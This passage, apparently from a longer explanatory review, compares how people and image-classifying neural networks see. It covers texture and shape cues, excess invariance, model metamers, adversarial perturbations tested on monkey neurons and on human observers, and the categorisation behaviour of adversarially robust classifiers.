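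Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

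| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

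Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. People also lost the most accuracy when local shape was missing, and CLIP's results were close to theirs. On this test, people and networks differ in degree, and better training removes much of the difference. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

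The table is better for comparing people with networks than for comparing one cue with another, because the treatments are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A small loss of accuracy after smoothing therefore doesn't show that texture matters little. After smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy while people lost 2%, so the network seems to depend on texture more than people do.

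Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, but Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both results fit a network that recognizes objects largely from small pieces.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that textures in the style-transfer pictures are harder to recognize than shapes. When they asked 88 people to name both, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can't choose a texture they don't recognize, so the 95.9% probably exaggerates their preference for shape. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that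 gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with clearer pictures, and they also criticize Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture. The size of the gap between people and networks is therefore uncertain, although standard networks depended more on texture in both experiments.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

Texture and shape are both visible, so a preference for one of them can't fully explain why networks respond to changes that people don't notice. Networks also make the opposite error, failing to respond to changes that people find obvious. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the two errors side by side. Let $D(x)$ be the network's label for a picture and $o(x)$ the label that a person would give. Changing $x$ to $x^*$ reveals excess sensitivity if

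$$D(x^*) \neq D(x) \quad \text{while} \quad o(x^*) = o(x)$$

and excess invariance if

$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad \text{while} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

A single classifier can make both errors. The earlier one does because it gives fur too much weight. It multiplies ears by 1 and fur by 5, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. A dog with values (1, 0.1) scores 1.5. Lowering fur to −0.25 leaves the dog's ears intact but brings the score to −0.25, so the answer changes to "cat". Changing the values to (−1, 0.5) gives the animal a cat's ears, but the score is still 1.5, so the answer stays "dog".

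To find such pictures in a real network, Jacobsen and colleagues built one in which every step is reversible. Its output contains as many numbers as the picture. The first 1,000, $z_s$, serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. The researchers took the logits from one photograph and the ignored numbers $\tilde z_n$ from another, then ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

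The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. A gradient search like the one Sabour and colleagues used gave approximately the same result in an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the label but not for using all the evidence. Adversarial training can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to give the same answer when the true class had changed. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered image of a horse, which no longer looked like a horse to people, shows how this could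 happen.

### Pictures that match only inside the network

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks:

1. Choose a photograph and a layer, and record the layer's activations.
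2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the layer's activations nearly match the recorded ones.
3. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than between two random photographs and the network gives both pictures the same class.
4. Ask people to assign the result to one of 16 categories.

Later layers receive only the output of the matched layer, so their activations match too. Sabour and colleagues had also copied activations, but they kept the picture close to an existing photograph. Feather and colleagues set no such limit, so their pictures could vary in any way that left the layer's activations unchanged.

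If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognize the resulting pictures. They did recognize those from early layers, but with pictures from the last layers of five standard networks, 22 people did little better than chance (about 6%), and many of the pictures looked like noise. Results were similar for five other networks with larger training sets and for networks trained without labels. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same problem with sounds.

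Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 favour shape but did not make its metamers easier for people to recognize. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still could not fully recognize the late-layer metamers of any network.

Robustness to attack and human-like invariance are separate properties. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (the rank correlation was 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. The one that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognizable metamers than the one whose first stage was modeled on the primary visual cortex.

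Metamers are the strongest evidence here that networks and people differ in kind in how they see, since a network can respond to apparent noise exactly as it does to a photograph of a dog. But much of the difference seems specific to each network, because the metamers that people failed to recognize usually also went unrecognized by other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers that matched several networks at once, which produced natural-looking, recognizable pictures for groups of convolutional networks but not for groups of transformers.

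Nobody can run the reverse test, because it would require recording and matching the activity of a whole stage of a person's visual system. So we don't know what a human metamer of this kind would look like to a network, or to another person. The search also starts from noise and can end far from any natural photograph, so it shows what a network ignores but not how often this causes errors in practice.

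### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Excess sensitivity is easier to test in animals, because researchers can measure how a neuron's response changes when they alter a picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. For each site $i$, they estimated the largest change in response $r_i$ that a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ could cause, averaged it over many photographs, and divided it by the site's normal variation between photographs, $\sigma_i$:

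$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \left| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta) \right|\right]$$

The division allows a comparison between neurons, which fire in spikes per second, and network units, whose activations have no natural scale.

PGD needs gradients, which a brain doesn't provide. Guo and colleagues therefore adapted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the recorded responses and attacked that model instead. They showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, retrained the model on the new recordings, and repeated the process over six days. With a budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

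The budgets ranged from 1 to 10. A budget of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of one 8-bit step. When 50 people judged whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they were right 51% of the time for perturbations of this size, compared with 50% for guessing.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons' true sensitivity could be higher, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model while the attack on the networks used their actual weights. An average perturbation of about 4 made sites respond to pictures from their least favoured category as strongly as they normally did to their favourite. A perturbation of 10 produced 310 spikes per second, compared with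 216 for unaltered pictures from the favourite category.

Single units in brains and ordinary networks therefore differ only in degree, and adversarial training can remove that difference. The monkey wouldn't necessarily misidentify the pictures, though. If a decision depends on the average of 100 sites, a perturbation that moves one site by a standard deviation and leaves the others unchanged moves the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Guo and colleagues designed a separate perturbation for each site, so they didn't test whether one perturbation could push many sites in a harmful direction together, as Sabour and colleagues had done with network units. They suggest that the brain may correct such errors across many neurons, or that primate vision may be less robust than it seems. Their recordings came from one animal.

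Two systems can be similarly sensitive to small changes and still represent images differently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex and an earlier visual area, V4. The networks' representations resembled one another but differed from the macaques'. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) got a more favourable result by studying small changes around individual pictures, using models that predict activity in human brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny perturbations shifted the predicted activity in brain-like directions in models built on robust networks, but not in those built on standard networks. How the brain itself responds to such perturbations remains unknown.

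*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that guiding convolutional networks with neural recordings during training makes them more resistant to adversarial attacks.

### People's responses to perturbations made for machines

Some evidence suggests that perturbations designed for networks also affect people, although far less. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of the same picture, such as one of an omelette. They had perturbed one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make networks classify it as a truck. People were asked to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others, and could look for as long as they wanted.

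People's choices changed with the question they had to answer, in the direction that the networks predicted. A simple preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain this, because it would lead people to choose the same copy whatever the question. Across 389 people and budgets of 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale, the average bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

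With the smallest budget, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. This effect is small (Cohen's $d$ = 0.18, meaning that the average shift was about a fifth of the spread between people). A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. These rates would be expected if the perturbation decided 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's, and the rest were guesses.

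People made few errors when classifying a single altered image, even with a perturbation budget of 16. An earlier experiment with 38 people did raise their error rate, by about 4 to 9 percentage points, but it used very brief glimpses and a budget of 32, which may have hidden important details. The forced choice between two pictures of omelettes reveals a weak influence that the visible omelette would normally overwhelm.

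People and networks therefore seem to share some of this sensitivity, though to very different degrees. This is consistent with Menn and colleagues' finding that averaged perturbations contain recognizable shapes, and it gives some support to Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations contain real evidence of the target class. When people compared two perturbations aimed at the same class, they tended to choose the one made with a transformer over the one made with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely, which may have made them more meaningful to people.

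Researchers agree less about how people interpret images that look like static or abstract patterns but receive a confident label from a network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this success to educated guesses based on colour and the limited choice of answers. When these factors were controlled, agreement between people and the network fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection because both of their pictures show the same object.

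### Recent large models and robust classifiers

Larger models resemble people on some visual tests but not others. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP on simple patterns. Some versions matched human data well on how one visible pattern masks another and on how people match contrasts, but poorly on detecting patterns so faint that people can barely see them. This mismatch seems relevant to adversarial perturbations, which are often as faint, though the experiment didn't include any.

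*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned large encoders, CLIP and DINO, to resist adversarial changes of up to 4/255. The models' image similarity scores then agreed better with people's judgements, even on unaltered images.

A stricter test uses pictures on which robust networks disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to find pictures that one classifier confidently labelled, say, "lion" and another "race car". They collected 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each classifier predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while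 the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The classifiers' results are not as bad as they look. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches whichever label a person chooses. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however human-like the classifiers are. None of the four scored much higher than the others, which is more informative, because a classifier that shared people's category boundaries could have scored around 85% and left the others below 50%.

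Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures, so the design didn't predetermine their average. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because pictures that expose disagreement between robust networks are unusually hard for such networks. But people mostly agreed about what the pictures showed, so ambiguous images don't explain the networks' errors. Classifiers that resist small perturbations still place some boundaries between classes differently from people.
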